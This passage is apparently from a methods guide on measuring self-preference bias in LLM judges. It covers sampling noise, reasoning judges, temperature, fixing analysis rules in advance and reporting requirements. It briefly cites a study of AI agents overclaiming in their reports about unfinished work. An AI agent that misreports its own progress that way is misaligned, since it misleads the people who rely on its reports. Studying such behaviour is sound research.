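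Shortening an answer is an easy way to create such pairs. Soumik (2026), in a second paper titled *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges complete answers alongside truncated versions, and they chose the complete one 88% to 100% of the time. Usami and colleagues made a graded version by adding requirements to an answer one at a time. When one answer met one more requirement than the other, Llama 3.1 8B picked it 61% of the time, compared with 94% and 100% for two Qwen judges. With five extra requirements, all three judges reached 100%, so a test using only that easier comparison would have missed the difference between them.

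The team also counts ties, refusals and unreadable verdicts for each judge, separately for pairs with and without its own answers. Formatting problems alone can make a run unusable. In one of Ayyagari's pilots, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts were unreadable until Ayyagari made the service enforce a fixed output format. Usami and colleagues set a 1% limit on unreadable verdicts and excluded a model that had wrapped 34% of its verdicts in code formatting. Kohli assigned unreadable verdicts at random, which was harmless because they made up less than 0.1% of the total, but at 24% it would pull every result towards chance.

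### Judges that reason before the verdict

Token probabilities are much less useful when the judge reasons first. Wang and colleagues measured the spread of GPT-4o's verdict probabilities when it chose between two answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it.

Probabilities can be extreme for other reasons too. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) recovered the exact probability that a Gemma model gave to the losing verdict in yes-or-no decisions, and the median was about one in ten billion. A log-odds of that size, 23, can dominate an average. If a service returns only the most likely tokens, the losing verdict may not be listed.

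The alternative is to sample the verdict several times. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of similar answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority, and a majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run result 95% of the time. The order of the answers changed at random between runs, so some of this variation was probably position bias rather than noise.

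More capable judges can be much more consistent. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged each of 774 reports by AI agents eight times, sorting them by how honestly they described unfinished work. All eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the reports, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time.

Eleven runs make sense when the verdict on one particular pair matters. For an average over many prompts, it is better to use the same calls on new prompts. If run-to-run noise accounts for a quarter of the variance in the per-prompt difference, running 180 prompts five times each takes as many calls as running 900 once but doubles the standard error, because repetition reduces the noise but not the differences between prompts. Ayyagari also found that the choice of prompts contributed more uncertainty to overall rankings than the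 judge's noise did. This design therefore uses its 3,200 repeated calls to measure the noise, and the main estimate uses one run per order.

Reasoning also makes each call use more tokens. Each judge makes 14,400 blind comparisons, so at 1,000 tokens of reasoning per verdict it would write 14.4 million tokens. Five runs would take 72 million tokens per judge.

Setting the temperature to 0 is a poor way to save calls. Ayyagari found that verdicts still changed between identical runs, from 0.13% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one benchmark to nearly 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A lower temperature can also increase the variation between questions, according to Miller. If a model's chances of success on different questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their variance is 1/12. At temperature 0, chances above one half become 1 and the rest become 0, which triples the variance to 1/4.

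### Fixing the rules in advance

Awuni and colleagues analysed their data in 72 ways, varying how they treated ties, which prompts they included and how large the judges were. The estimated family preference was positive every time but ranged from 0.039 to 0.231, with a median of 0.105. Their main result, 0.067, was in the lowest quarter of these estimates. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly secure, but a researcher who chose an analysis after seeing the results could report anything from the smallest estimate to one almost six times as large.

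The range of results can be even wider. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency of a first number to influence a later estimate. Across 2,430 defensible versions of the experiment, the effect ranged from reversed to well above the range seen in humans.

Even a minor rule, such as how to count refusals, can change the result. Suppose the judge with 58% support for its own answers refuses to choose in 6% of those comparisons. Excluding the refusals leaves its support at 58%, but counting them as losses lowers it to 54.5% and halves its 7-point excess over the outsiders.

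The team should therefore write down its rules after the pilot and before the main run. For this design they could be:

- A tie, or a reversal when the order changes, counts as half a win for each answer.
- If any judge's verdict on a comparison is missing or unreadable, that comparison is dropped for all four judges, in both orders.
- A prompt is dropped if any of its six answers is cut off or is a refusal.
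- A judge is left out of the main result if more than 1% of its verdicts are unreadable or it picks fewer than 80% of the obvious winners.
- The main result is the difference in support, with Holm's correction across the judges that remain. Results in log-odds, and results without reversed pairs, are secondary.

Awuni and colleagues used a rule of this kind to exclude Falcon 40B, which declared a tie in 88.5% of its verdicts, compared with an average of 3.4% for the other judges. They set the criteria before calculating any preference scores, so they could not be suspected of excluding the model to get a convenient result. They also set aside about a third of their prompts before the analysis, and the estimate from those prompts alone was 0.062.

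A team that fixes its analysis rules in advance can still run every reasonable variant and publish the range of results, as long as it tells readers which variant it chose beforehand. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) suggests registering a study in stages, so that the team can develop prompts in a pilot before fixing them.

### What others need to repeat the study

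Usami and colleagues define a judge as the combination of the model version, the template that formats the conversation, the grading instructions, the sampling settings, the program that reads the verdict and the system that runs the model. Changing any of these creates a different judge, so a model's name is not enough to identify one. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) offers a checklist of 45 questions that also covers the date of access, the cost and any prompts or models that the researchers tried and rejected.

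For a study of self-preference, the report should include:

- the exact judging prompts, with and without labels, and every component of each judge
- the frozen answers, how the team generated them and what it removed from them
- the assignment of rivals, orders and labels, and the number of prompts as well as the number of calls
- the quality reference and, if it consists of other models, their developers
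- each judge's reversals, ties, refusals and unreadable verdicts, and its results on the checks
- the rules set in advance, with dates, and any departures from them
- each judge's self-vote rate, the outsiders' support for the same answers, and the difference with its interval, including for judges that showed no effect

The team should also publish every raw verdict, because others may not be able to collect them again. An older Gemini model that Ayyagari had planned to use as a judge was withdrawn while the study was under way.
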